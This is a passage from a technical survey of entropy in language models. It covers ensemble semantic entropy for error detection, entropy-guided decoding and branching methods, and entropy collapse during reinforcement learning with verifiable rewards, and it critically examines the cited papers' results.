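Semantic Energy therefore recovers some information about unanimous answers, but still ranks many of them wrongly. Ma and colleagues did not compare it with perplexity, which also varies between questions with unanimous answers, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the level of the logits. They also acknowledge that the training loss does not fix this level, because it depends only on probabilities. Any link between the level and familiarity comes indirectly from how training starts and is regularised. A misconception that appeared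 often in the training data could plausibly have high logits too.

### Comparing several models

Two models that each repeat one answer can still contradict each other. Ensemble semantic entropy, from Wei and colleagues, picks up such disagreement by applying the ensemble formula of Malinin and Gales to meanings:

$$H\Big[\tfrac{1}{L}\sum_i p_i\Big]=\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{L}\sum_i H[p_i]}_{\text{within models}}+\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{L}\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p)}_{\text{between models}}$$

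Here $p_i$ is model $i$'s distribution over meanings, and $\bar p$ is the average of all $L$ models' distributions. Two programs are put in the same meaning cluster if they give identical outputs on a set of generated tests.

Mixing three programs from Qwen3-8B with three from GLM4-9B reduced the share of problems with at least five programs in the largest cluster to 6%, from 49% and 31% for the two models separately. Wei and colleagues also measured the share of correct solutions a system could accept while accepting at most 10% of the wrong ones. This share rose from 62% to 79% for Qwen3-8B when GLM4-9B wrote half of the 12 programs, and from 36% to 77% for Qwen3-Coder-30B when the smaller Qwen3-8B wrote half.

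The benefit of combining models depended on the pairing. Pairing gpt-oss-20B with a model from another family strengthened the correlation between entropy and the share of hidden tests passed from −0.60 to −0.71. Pairing gpt-oss-120B with a smaller model from the same family left the correlation at about −0.67. Models from the same family may share training data and mistakes. The comparisons are imperfect because adding a second model changes the programs being tested as well as the uncertainty score.

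*CoE* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Collaborative Entropy, which equals ensemble semantic entropy when all models have equal weight, on 200 TriviaQA questions. With Llama and Qwen, it had an AUROC of 0.683, compared with 0.670 for the average of their separate semantic entropies. Adding Mistral widened the gap to 0.772 against 0.687. However, discarding the answers with the highest Collaborative Entropy did not leave more accurate answers than discarding by average semantic entropy did, so the practical benefit is uncertain.

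The two terms in the formula can also help identify false alarms. If two models each split their answers evenly between the same two meanings, the within-model term is 0.69 nats and the between-model term is zero. Sun and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that a question has several reasonable answers, although two models guessing between the same options would produce it too. If all the models give the same wrong answer every time, both terms are zero and the error goes undetected.

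### Training a model to vary its answers

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* changes the model instead of the score. One method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on several differently worded versions of each correct answer. Another, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains it to prefer a list of varied wordings over a list of near-copies. Both methods vary only the wording during training, in the hope that the model's answers will then differ in meaning when it does not know the correct one.

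After fine-tuning, the model that had answered "Orange" to the Broncos question gave combinations of silver, blue, black, gold and crimson. For a question it had answered correctly with "Water", its new answers were longer and more varied but still named water. With the alarm threshold set to accept 80% of correct answers, 33.7% of errors on NQ-Open went undetected before supervised fine-tuning on varied answers and 19.0% afterwards. On SQuAD, the share of undetected errors was 30.3% before and 22.4% afterwards.

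The table compares the training methods. The AUROCs are averages over three models and three datasets, and the accuracies are averages over the three models on TriviaQA.

| Training | AUROC of semantic entropy | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.712 | 65% |
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 0.736 | 55% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on varied answers | 0.749 | 58% |
| DPO for varied answers | 0.746 | 66% |
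| Both methods for varied answers | 0.761 | 58% |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about half of the best gain in AUROC, so variety explains only part of it. The best combination made the models less accurate on TriviaQA, although accuracy changed little on the other two datasets. DPO alone improved detection less but did not reduce average accuracy.

It is also unclear whether fine-tuning exposes uncertainty already present in the original model. The Broncos answers changed from one plausible mistake to several less plausible ones, and none was the correct answer, white. The fine-tuned models' semantic entropy detected the original models' errors better than the original models' own semantic entropy did in four of nine comparisons, and worse in five. At least some of the improvement therefore seems to come from changing the model's answers, which limits the use of fine-tuning for checking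 a model that is already deployed.

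## How is entropy used to guide decoding?

Decoding turns a model's next-token distributions into text. Some decoding methods use entropy to choose the next token, and others use it to decide where to use extra computation. Almost all use token entropy. Methods that allocate computation this way can cut the number of generated tokens by half or more. Their gains in accuracy over simpler decoders are smaller and less certain, partly because high entropy at a position may reflect only a choice between wordings.

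### Limiting the set of candidate tokens

A model gives a little probability to thousands of unsuitable tokens, so it will sample some of them over a long response. Truncation removes the least likely tokens before sampling. Cao and colleagues describe it as a standard way to counter the rise in entropy over long texts, though one that makes outputs less diverse.

Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold. In the Australian example, a threshold of 0.9 removes Melbourne. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.07, a tenth of Canberra's 0.7, so min-p keeps all three cities, including Melbourne at 0.1.

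Min-p applies the same cutoff to any two distributions with the same top probability, even if one spreads the rest over two tokens and the other over hundreds. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2025), in *Top-H Decoding*, propose limiting the entropy of the candidate set instead. If $p$ is the model's distribution and $q$ is the same distribution restricted to a set $S$ and rescaled to add up to 1, their method looks for

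$$\max_S \sum_{i\in S}p_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad H(q)\le\alpha H(p)$$

with $\alpha$ usually set to 0.4. They prove that keeping as much probability as possible also keeps $q$ as close as possible to $p$, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They also prove that finding the best set is NP-hard, so Top-H uses a fast approximation:

1. Sort the tokens from most to least likely.
2. Add them to the set one at a time, recomputing the entropy of $q$ after each addition.
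3. Stop before the token that would push this entropy above $\alpha H(p)$, and sample from the set.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues compared this method with an exhaustive search over subsets of the 15 most likely tokens. The method kept nearly as much probability as the best subset. It added at most about 4% to the time per token.

The limit is so strict that Top-H behaves much like greedy decoding unless the distribution is very spread out. In the Australian example, the entropy is 0.80 nats, so the limit is 0.32. Canberra alone has an entropy of zero, but adding Sydney raises it to 0.53, which is over the limit, so Top-H always picks Canberra. Among $K$ equally likely tokens, Top-H keeps at most $K^{0.4}$, so it keeps one out of two, one out of five and two out of ten.

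This may explain why its advantage is largest at high temperatures, where other samplers let in many poor tokens. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Temperature | Top-p | Min-p | Top-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9% | 48.9% | 76.4% |
| 1.5 | 23.8% | 58.0% | 70.5% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 13.7% | 39.4% |

The paper's headline gain of 25.63 points over min-p is the difference in the bottom row, although the abstract attributes it to creative writing. Few people would choose a temperature of 2 for arithmetic, since it halves even Top-H's accuracy. Oddly, min-p's accuracy rises when the temperature goes from 1 to 1.5. With the same model, Top-H's win rate was up to 17 points higher than min-p's on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions with GPT-4o as the judge.

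Other researchers found smaller differences. In *Entropy-Guided LLM Decoding via Probabilistic Circuits*, Chen, Israel and colleagues tested three models on GSM8K and common-sense questions, and Top-H scored within 1.4 points of min-p in all six comparisons. In *Entropy-informed Decoding*, Evans, Ganesh and Ardon (2026) tested Top-H on Llama 3.2 3B at a temperature of 0.6. It did not beat greedy decoding on any of four benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science.

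### Correcting for the entropy of future text

Top-H uses only the entropy at the current position. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, also take into account how uncertain the model would be after choosing each candidate. Their method, EPIC, changes the probability $q(y)$ of a candidate token $y$ to

$$q_\alpha(y)\propto q(y)\,e^{-\alpha H_k(y)}$$

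where $H_k(y)$ is the lookahead entropy, the total token entropy that the model would be expected to meet over the next $k$ tokens. The $\alpha$ here is unrelated to the one in Top-H. A positive value favours candidates with predictable continuations, and a negative value favours those that leave more options open.

The table shows the formula applied to the two-token version of the Australian example with $k=1$, first with an $\alpha$ of 0.2, the largest value Ahmed and Singh encountered, and then with the sign reversed.

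| Candidate | Original probability | Lookahead entropy (nats) | Probability at α = 0.2 | Probability at α = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.70 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Sydney | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | 1.39 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Computing the lookahead entropy of every token in the vocabulary would be too slow. EPIC avoids most of this work with the Gumbel-max trick, which adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. This is equivalent to sampling from the softmax probabilities. Suppose the noise changes the logits of Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne from 1.95, 0.69 and 0 to 2.25, 2.09 and −0.50, and the lookahead entropy is known to be between 0 and 2 nats. With an $\alpha$ of 0.2, the correction can change the gap between two candidates by at most 0.4. Melbourne is 2.75 behind Canberra and cannot be picked,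 so EPIC doesn't compute its lookahead entropy. After subtracting the corrections for the other two, Canberra has 2.25 and Sydney has 1.95, so EPIC picks Canberra. Ahmed and Singh estimate that about four lookahead computations per token are enough.

They choose $\alpha$ by minimising cross-entropy on sample text, which may come from people or a larger model. They prove that at this value, the average lookahead entropy of the model's choices matches that of the sample text. The proof covers only tokens chosen after a passage of sample text, whereas the drift Cao and colleagues found builds up in a model's own text. In Ahmed and Singh's experiments, though, the entropy of generated text stayed close to the target.

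A single value of $\alpha$ can favor either low or high entropy, but not both. A positive $\alpha$ makes a candidate that leads to low-entropy repetition more likely, although Ahmed and Singh say that the formula makes both repetitive text and gibberish less likely.

On story writing, a GPT-5 judge preferred EPIC to min-p 58% of the time, compared with 54% for top-k sampling, which keeps a fixed number of tokens. On news summaries, EPIC won 56% of comparisons with min-p. These win rates are averages over ten runs of the judge on the same texts, so they do not show how much the results would vary with newly sampled texts. On GSM8K, EPIC scored 85.4% and greedy decoding 79.3%. All the reported accuracies are consistent with a subset of 82 questions, on which EPIC would have answered 70 correctly and greedy decoding 65.

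Chen and colleagues tested a related idea, estimating future entropy with a much simpler model trained to imitate the language model. On Llama 3.1 8B, even the best of their three versions for each dataset scored 1.3 to 2.2 points below the best ordinary sampler. On Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, the best version was at most 0.3 points ahead. These results suggest that knowing the entropy of future text may add little on reasoning problems, although they don't test EPIC directly.

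### Branching at uncertain positions

Researchers often improve accuracy by generating many responses to the same question. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, samples several complete responses and takes the most common final answer. It uses as much computation on easy questions as on hard ones, and may generate the same text repeatedly across responses. Branching methods instead split a response into two or more branches where entropy is high, and the branches share all the text before the split. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Entropy-Tree* that this improves accuracy and calibration on reasoning tasks.

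Evans and colleagues apply this idea to beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial responses, extends each with its most likely next tokens and keeps the extensions with the highest total probability. Their method, EDEN, varies the number of extensions with the token entropy. It divides the entropy by its maximum, $\ln V$ for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, multiplies the result by five and rounds to a whole number, with a minimum of one.

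With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, EDEN creates a second branch only when the entropy is at least 3.5 nats, equivalent to about 30 equally likely tokens. An even split between two tokens has an entropy of only 0.69 nats, so it does not create a second branch. EDEN can also compute the entropy over just the 20 most likely tokens, which lowers the threshold to about 0.9 nats, but this is still too high for an even split between two tokens.

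The table gives accuracies for Llama 3.2 3B with responses of at most 400 tokens. An expansion extends one partial response once, and beam search with three partial responses used 1,200 expansions.

| Decoder | GSM8K | MATH500 | HumanEval (programs) | SciBench (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.5% | 27.4% | 27.0% | 4.9% |
| Majority vote of five | 78.7% | 30.8% | 19.6% | 4.1% |
| Beam search | 81.5% | 29.2% | 28.8% | 6.9% |
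| EDEN | 80.5% | 32.8% | 31.3% | 7.4% |
| Expansions used by EDEN | 598 | 840 | 965 | 1,018 |

EDEN used half as many expansions as beam search on GSM8K and 15% to 30% fewer on the other benchmarks, with similar accuracy. It was more accurate than majority voting on all four benchmarks, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap on each. The five complete responses used in majority voting can take up to 2,000 tokens, so EDEN matched its accuracy with less computation. Majority voting works poorly for programming because two correct programs are seldom identical. On HumanEval, it did worse than greedy decoding. EDEN is harder to run in parallel on a graphics processor because its number of branches varies, so its savings in time may be smaller than its savings in expansions.

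Evans and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, branching more where entropy is higher finds higher-probability continuations than using a fixed number of branches with the same budget. A more probable continuation can still be wrong, so the proof does not guarantee better answers.

*EAGer* (Scalena, Zotos and colleagues, 2025) works with much longer chains of reasoning. It computes token entropy over the 20 most likely tokens. When the entropy reaches a threshold, usually between 2.0 and 2.5 nats, it continues one copy of the response with the most likely token and another with the second most likely. It stops branching once there are 32 responses. Ten mathematics problems are enough to set the threshold for a model.

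This basic version, EAGER-init, needs no answer labels. The table compares it with 32 independently sampled responses on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Accuracy is the share of problems that a majority vote answers correctly.

| Model | 32 full responses | EAGER-init | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 70% | 70% | about 53% |
| DeepSeek 8B | 67% | 60% | about 64% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 83% | 80% | about 50% |
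| SmolLM 3B | 0% | 23% | about 64% |

For the three larger models, EAGER-init solved as many problems as full sampling or one or two fewer, while generating at most half as many tokens. SmolLM is a special case because it kept getting stuck repeating the same words under full sampling.

SmolLM also produced the paper's headline result, a 37% increase in pass@k, which matches its rise from 53% to 73% on AIME 2025. That result comes from the full version of EAGER, which uses the correct answers to find unsolved problems and spends more computation on them. Retrying only the failures cannot lower pass@k. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that this is an unfair advantage at test time, and intend the full version for settings such as RLVR, where the answers are known.

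A version called EAGER-adapt has no access to the correct answers and gives the saved computation to questions that reached the limit of 32 responses. Scalena and colleagues compared it with ESC, which samples ordinary responses in small batches and stops once their answers agree. Since ESC also saves tokens, this comes closer to a comparison at equal compute. On AIME 2025, the two methods used similar numbers of tokens with Qwen3 4B and with DeepSeek 8B. With Qwen3 4B, each solved 80% of problems at least once. With DeepSeek 8B, ESC solved 80% and EAGER-adapt solved 77%, although another table in the paper gives EAGER-adapt 80% with fewer tokens. EAGER-adapt did better than ESC with the other two models, and it finished in at most half the time with all four because ESC has to wait for each batch.

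*Think Twice Before You Write* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) branches only after the model has written a complete response. The method finds the tokens with the highest entropy and cuts the response just before each one. It then picks one of these partial responses, adds the most likely next token and samples the rest. If the original response already had that token there, the new branch starts with the same token.

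On 40 problems from AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 45% to 97.5%. On GSM8K it rose from 84.2% to 99.6%. These gains compare one attempt with many. The method checks whether each finished response is correct, and the higher figures appear to count a problem as solved once any response passes, so they resemble pass@k. If every ordinary attempt had an independent 45% chance of success, six attempts would solve 97% of problems without using entropy. Ordinary sampling would need more attempts in practice because problems differ in difficulty, but a fair test would give it the same checker and the same number of tokens.

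### Does high entropy mark a decision worth exploring?

All these branching methods rely on the idea that important token choices occur where entropy is high. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) tested this by resampling the rest of a response 16 times from each of ten positions. At five of them, entropy had jumped from the previous token, and at the other five it had changed least or fallen. Restarting at the jumps produced more varied text and conclusions than restarting at the other positions. The choice of token at some high-entropy positions can therefore change the conclusion, although more varied conclusions are not necessarily more accurate.

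At other high-entropy positions, only the wording is uncertain. In the earlier example about Marie Curie's university, entropy is highest at "She" and close to zero at "Paris", which is the answer. Branching at the most uncertain token would produce two versions of the same sentence. *SEMIE* makes this objection to token-level methods in general and proposes branching where semantic entropy is high instead. This takes more compute because it requires sampling several continuations.

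Entropy also does not determine how close the leading candidates are. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, they are tied, and the entropy is 0.69 nats. If one token has a probability of 0.5 and fifty others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 2.65 nats, but the leader is fifty times as likely as any rival. In the argument behind EDEN, the gap between the best candidate and its rivals shrinks as entropy rises, but these two distributions are a counterexample. EAGER's threshold of 2.0 nats corresponds to more than seven effective choices, so EAGER never branches at a simple choice between two options.

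Some important decisions have low entropy. *Native Active Perception as Reasoning for Omni-Modal Understanding* (2026) examined steps at which an AI agent changed direction, for example from scanning material to verifying a finding. Entropy was above the run's average at 79% of these steps. The paper attributes the other 21% mostly to short runs and easy questions. Confident errors are a more serious problem, because their entropy is too low to make any of these methods explore an alternative.

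Simpler rules can find many of the same positions. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) measured token entropy in wrong solutions to AIME problems from four reasoning models. Entropy was consistently high just after a paragraph break and near zero at a typical position. Breaks made up 2% to 3% of positions, but 18% to 35% of the most uncertain positions were within two tokens of one. A program can find paragraph breaks by searching the text, without running the model again. Branching there also means that a new branch starts after a complete paragraph instead of mid-sentence. An entropy-based method would need to beat branching at paragraph breaks to show that measuring entropy is worthwhile.

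Much of EAGER's benefit may come from recognising hard questions. Scalena and colleagues found a correlation of −0.55 between the height of the entropy peaks in Qwen3 4B's responses to a question and the share of those responses that were correct. They also say most of the savings come from easy questions, which end up with few branches. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that average entropy identifies hard questions better than it separates right from wrong attempts at the same question. Branching less on easy questions can save a lot of computation even if many of the branches start at unimportant words.

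### Stopping when entropy settles

Entropy can also indicate when to stop generating. *ERR+* (2026) reports that on mathematics problems, entropy falls more sharply during correct responses than during wrong ones. In its example of a wrong response, entropy stays high throughout.

He et al. use entropy to decide whether to accept a finished response or try again. They measure token entropy at each marker that closes the model's reasoning. The method accepts the response if the mean and variance of these values are both below set thresholds. Otherwise, it continues or starts another attempt. The thresholds can be tuned on training problems.

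On average, the method needed 1.3 to 1.4 attempts per problem on GSM8K and 1.6 to 1.9 on AMC 2023, with a maximum of 23. Sampling 23 responses to every problem would take far more computation. But because the method also checks whether responses are correct, these figures do not show how well the entropy rule would work alone. A rule that stops when entropy is low would accept a confident wrong answer before the model had tried anything else.

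ESC stops when several answers agree, so it has the same weakness if a model repeats a mistake. Wording affects it less because it compares only the final answers.

### Choosing how many tokens to draft

Speculative decoding uses extra computation to generate text faster. A small draft model, or extra prediction heads attached to the main model, proposes several future tokens. The main model checks them in one pass and keeps those before the first rejection. Long drafts save time in predictable text, but in unpredictable text the main model rejects most of the draft, and the computation spent checking it is wasted. A poor choice of draft length slows generation but should not make the answer worse, so using entropy to set draft length is safer than using it to decide when to stop or branch.

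Chen (2026) tested this in *EntMTP* with the 2023 model Vicuna 7B and an existing set of prediction heads called Hydra. The heads propose a tree of possible continuations, and a larger tree takes longer to check. EntMTP first finds the fastest trees for each kind of task. While generating, it switches to a large tree when a confidence score is high and to a small one when the score is low. The table gives tokens per second on 100 prompts per task. ShareGPT is a set of conversations.

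| Method | HumanEval | GSM8K | ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drafting | 38.2 | 33.7 | 35.4 |
| Hydra's standard tree | 109.0 | 102.4 | 109.0 |
| One fixed tree per task | 123.4 | 109.7 | 116.9 |
| Switching between two trees | 124.7 | 112.0 | 117.5 |

EntMTP was 8% to 14% faster than standard Hydra, but most of the gain came from choosing a better fixed tree for each task. Switching trees during generation added only 0.5% to 2.1%.

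The switch does not use entropy either, despite the method's name. Its score is the largest of the main model's top probability $p_0$ and a series of products of $p_0$ and the heads' top probabilities. None of those products can exceed $p_0$, so the score is always $p_0$. Chen tried thresholds from 0.001 to 0.05. The most likely token rarely has a probability that low, so by this formula the method would seldom switch to the small tree.

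Entropy was also a weak predictor of how many drafted tokens the main model would accept. On GSM8K and HumanEval, entropy-based measures were the best predictors available, but their correlations with the number of accepted tokens were below 0.22 in absolute value. On ShareGPT, the number of tokens accepted in recent steps was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.49.

*AdaMTP* (2026) uses entropy directly, ending a draft when entropy rises by more than a threshold from one drafted token to the next. With a suitable threshold, the main model accepts as many tokens per step as it does with full-length drafts, because it would have rejected most of the omitted tokens. *Adaptive Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) points out that when all the heads run in the same pass, the computation for drafting is finished before any drafted token is available. Ending the draft early can then save only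 the work of checking the omitted tokens.

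## What happens to entropy during reinforcement learning?

During reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, policy entropy usually falls steeply in the first few hundred updates, while accuracy rises quickly and then levels off. Researchers call this drop in entropy "entropy collapse". In 2025, one group fitted a simple formula linking entropy to accuracy. Another group found that a fifth of the tokens account for most of the entropy, and that training on only those tokens works at least as well as training on all of them. Neither result shows that entropy has to fall for accuracy to rise.

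### Entropy collapse

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits the observation to DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Qiying Yu and colleagues released in March 2025. Two months later, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported much broader measurements in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They trained 11 base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. They used four training algorithms, GRPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ and PRIME, which differ mainly in how they estimate advantages. The main runs had no entropy bonus and no penalty for drifting from the starting model, two common ways of slowing entropy loss.

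Entropy dropped sharply at the start of every run and kept falling towards zero, while accuracy on the validation problems rose fast and then levelled off. The table gives averages over the 11 models, each trained for 2,400 gradient steps.

| Gradient steps completed | Share of the entropy loss | Share of the accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 73% | 76% |
| 800 | 94% | 93% |

The last two-thirds of training therefore produced only about 7% of the gain. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a separate GRPO run, where entropy was largely gone after about 175 steps and the test score levelled off around then. Its explanation is that a model with very little entropy keeps sampling the same few solutions, so it gets no new information from its own attempts.

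At zero policy entropy, all the responses GRPO samples for a prompt are identical, so every advantage is zero. But even an average of 0.01 nats per token leaves the equivalent of about 22,000 equally likely responses of 1,000 tokens. Many of these may differ only in wording, but a low average alone does not mean that the model has stopped exploring. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which entropy was low while the validation score was still climbing, and concludes that entropy alone is not enough to distinguish collapse from useful sharpening.

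Collapse also depends on the training set-up. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that raising one of GRPO's clipping thresholds made entropy rise during training, and that entropy fell further on prompts like those in the training data than on other prompts. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, entropy can fall or rise sharply. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) links both changes to a growing mismatch between the probabilities computed during generation and those computed during training.

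Entropy collapse can also make it harder to detect errors. Jin and colleagues found that, before GRPO training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave its correct responses higher probabilities per token than its wrong ones. Training raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap between them. This effect was stronger when they deliberately lowered entropy further. Scores such as perplexity rely on this gap to distinguish correct responses from wrong ones, so they probably become less useful after training.

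### A formula linking entropy to accuracy

Cui and colleagues plotted validation accuracy $R$ against policy entropy $H$ throughout training and found that one curve described each run well:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are positive and fitted separately for each model and dataset. The term $e^H$ is the effective number of choices per token, so under the formula, accuracy falls by $a$ with each additional effective choice. A model with no entropy has one effective choice, which gives the predicted accuracy ceiling of $b-a$. The constant $b$ is the predicted accuracy at zero effective choices, which no model can have.

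The next table uses made-up constants, $a=0.3$ and $b=0.8$.

| Policy entropy (nats) | Effective choices per token | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.82 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 47% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |

The slope of the curve is $-a\,e^H$, so the same fall in entropy goes with a smaller gain in performance as entropy approaches zero. In the example, performance rises 14 points as entropy falls from 0.6 to 0.3 nats, and 10.5 points as it falls from 0.3 to zero. Cui and colleagues describe $a$ as the rate at which a model converts entropy into performance, though the rate equals $a$ only at zero entropy.

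With only two constants, the formula fitted more than 200 measurements. It held for mathematics and programming, and for both base and instruction-tuned models. The same curve fitted Qwen2.5-7B when it was trained with GRPO, RLOO or PRIME, so the constants seem to depend more on the model and the data than on the algorithm. Within the Qwen2.5 family, both constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of model size. Cui and colleagues argue that researchers could therefore estimate a large model's ceiling by training only smaller ones. Comparing families is harder because the team trained the weaker families on easier problems.

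They also tested whether the start of a run could predict accuracy later in the run. For the Qwen2.5 models, they fitted the constants to the first 36 training steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200. The average root-mean-square error was 0.9% in mathematics and 1.2% in programming. For accuracy at the end of training, the errors were 0.5% and 1.9%.

These are small errors for a curve fitted to 15% of the run. But the formula has no term for time, so it cannot predict how fast entropy will fall, and predicting accuracy at step 150 requires knowing the entropy at that step. The constants alone predict only the ceiling, and that prediction holds only if the rest of the run stays on the same curve.

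### Is accuracy bought with entropy?

Cui and colleagues interpret the curve to mean that the model uses up entropy to gain accuracy and stops improving when it has none left. The fit alone cannot establish this, because any two quantities that change quickly at first and then level off will trace a smooth curve when plotted against each other. Suppose that entropy halves every 100 steps and, for an unrelated reason, so does the gap between accuracy and its final value. A plot of accuracy against entropy is then a straight line, and early measurements predict later ones exactly.

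The fitted curve is close to a straight line at low entropy. With the constants in the example, it stays within 0.4 points of a straight line between zero and 0.3 nats. Its accuracy in that range is therefore weak evidence for any mechanism that requires an exponential.

It is also plausible that rising accuracy and falling entropy have a common cause. When a model learns to prefer a correct method to three bad ones, its accuracy rises because it has learned which method is correct, and its entropy falls as a side effect. Its entropy would have fallen just as much if it had learned to prefer one of the bad methods. However, losing variety could still prevent a model from finding better methods later, which is the more important worry about collapse.

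To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change entropy directly and measure what happens to accuracy. Cui and colleagues did this and found no relationship between the entropy they imposed and performance. Jin and colleagues found that accuracy could keep rising while entropy stayed near its starting level. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) leaves open whether there is a direct causal link. Cui and colleagues also say that the formula may not be universal, since entropy followed different patterns in projects that used other starting models or responses written by a different model.

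The formula is therefore most useful for monitoring runs that do nothing to keep entropy from falling. It can give an early warning that such a run will level off at, say, 50% accuracy, but it does not show that 50% is the most that reinforcement learning could achieve with that model.

### Which tokens carry the entropy

Policy entropy is an average over token positions, and entropy varies greatly between them. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured token entropy at more than a million positions in Qwen3-8B's answers to AIME 2024 and 2025 problems, generated in reasoning mode at a temperature of 1. About half the positions had an entropy below 0.01 nats, where the model is almost certain of the next token. Only 20% were above 0.672 nats, roughly the entropy of a 60–40 choice between two tokens.

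These figures imply that the most uncertain fifth of positions contributes at least 0.13 nats to the average entropy, while the most certain half contributes at most about 0.005. Policy entropy can therefore approach zero only if most of the uncertain positions become nearly certain. If the average falls to 0.05 nats, at most 7% of positions can still have entropy above 0.672 nats.

Wang and colleagues then listed the tokens with the highest average entropy, leaving out any that appeared 100 times or fewer. Many were words that connect steps of reasoning:

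- "wait", "however" and "unless", which mark a contrast or a change of direction
- "thus", "also", "since" and "because", which link one step to another
- "suppose", "assume", "given" and "define", which set up a derivation

The lowest-entropy tokens were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens forking tokens, because the reasoning can go in different directions there. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) also found high entropy at words such as "first", "because" and "however", and found that models tended to check or correct their own work where entropy was high.

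Wang and colleagues tested whether these positions matter by giving them a different temperature from the rest. Lowering the temperature only where entropy exceeded 0.672 nats reduced accuracy on AIME much more than lowering it only elsewhere. Raising it at the high-entropy positions gave much better results than raising it at the others, where a higher temperature could make the model write nonsense.

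The nonsense is easy to explain without any special role for forking tokens. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.999 and a single wrong one has 0.001. At a temperature of 2, the wrong token's probability rises to 0.03, so a mistake that happened once in a thousand tokens happens about once in 33. Accuracy fell when sampling was less random at the uncertain positions, which is stronger evidence because it suggests that at least some of the choices there affect the answer.

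Other high-entropy tokens affect only the wording, as in the Marie Curie example. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) criticizes entropy-based methods for this reason, citing a position where the model's probability is split between "company" and "company's". It proposes substituting other tokens at a position, generating several continuations from each and checking whether the outcomes differ. This directly measures whether a token is a fork, but it requires many extra responses, whereas entropy can be calculated while generating the original one.

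*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) found that, during training, high-entropy tokens were also somewhat more common in wrong responses than in right ones. About a quarter of the tokens had high entropy. Among low-entropy tokens, the distribution of entropy was almost identical in right and wrong responses.

### How training changes the uncertain tokens

RLVR mostly preserves which positions are uncertain. Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen3-14B base model with DAPO for 1,360 steps and generated responses with the final model. They computed the entropy at every position in those responses using checkpoints from several stages of training. The 20% of positions with the highest entropy under the final model overlapped by 87% with the top 20% under the base model, compared with the 20% overlap expected by chance.

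Entropy values changed more, mainly at positions where entropy was already high. They tended to increase there, the opposite of what happens in a collapse. The training recipe probably explains the difference. In their main runs, Cui and colleagues clipped changes in a token's probability at 20% in both directions. Wang and colleagues followed DAPO in allowing increases of up to 28%, which tends to keep entropy up. Wang and colleagues' results therefore describe uncertain tokens in a run where entropy did not collapse, and may not apply to runs where it does.

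*What Broke & Why* measured how much training had changed each of 2,048 tokens in responses to 32 mathematics prompts. The rank correlation between a token's entropy and the size of the change was 0.95. The 10% of tokens with the highest entropy accounted for 70% of the total change, and the top half accounted for 99.8%.

Some of this concentration would occur whatever the model was learning. By the softmax formula, increasing a token's logit by a small amount $\delta$ raises its probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$. That is $0.25\,\delta$ for a probability of 0.5 but $0.0099\,\delta$ for a probability of 0.99, about 25 times less. Even random changes to the logits would mostly affect the uncertain tokens, so the concentration does not show that training changes these tokens' probabilities because they are important for reasoning.

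Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of numerals and mathematical symbols as well as connecting words. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) sorted the tokens whose probabilities changed most into categories. Numerals and mathematical symbols had a slightly higher share (0.039) than words that structure an argument (0.031). The paper also found that entropy fell most at tokens unrelated to the task, while tokens important to the reasoning became more frequent. Some of the entropy lost in training may therefore be variety that does not help with the task.

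### Training on a fifth of the tokens

If the important decisions are at high-entropy positions, a model might learn just as well from those positions alone. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing one part of DAPO. For each batch of responses, they found the threshold $\tau$ that only the top 20% of token entropies reach. They then multiplied each token's term in the training objective by

$$\mathbb{I}[H_t\ge\tau]=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } H_t\ge\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

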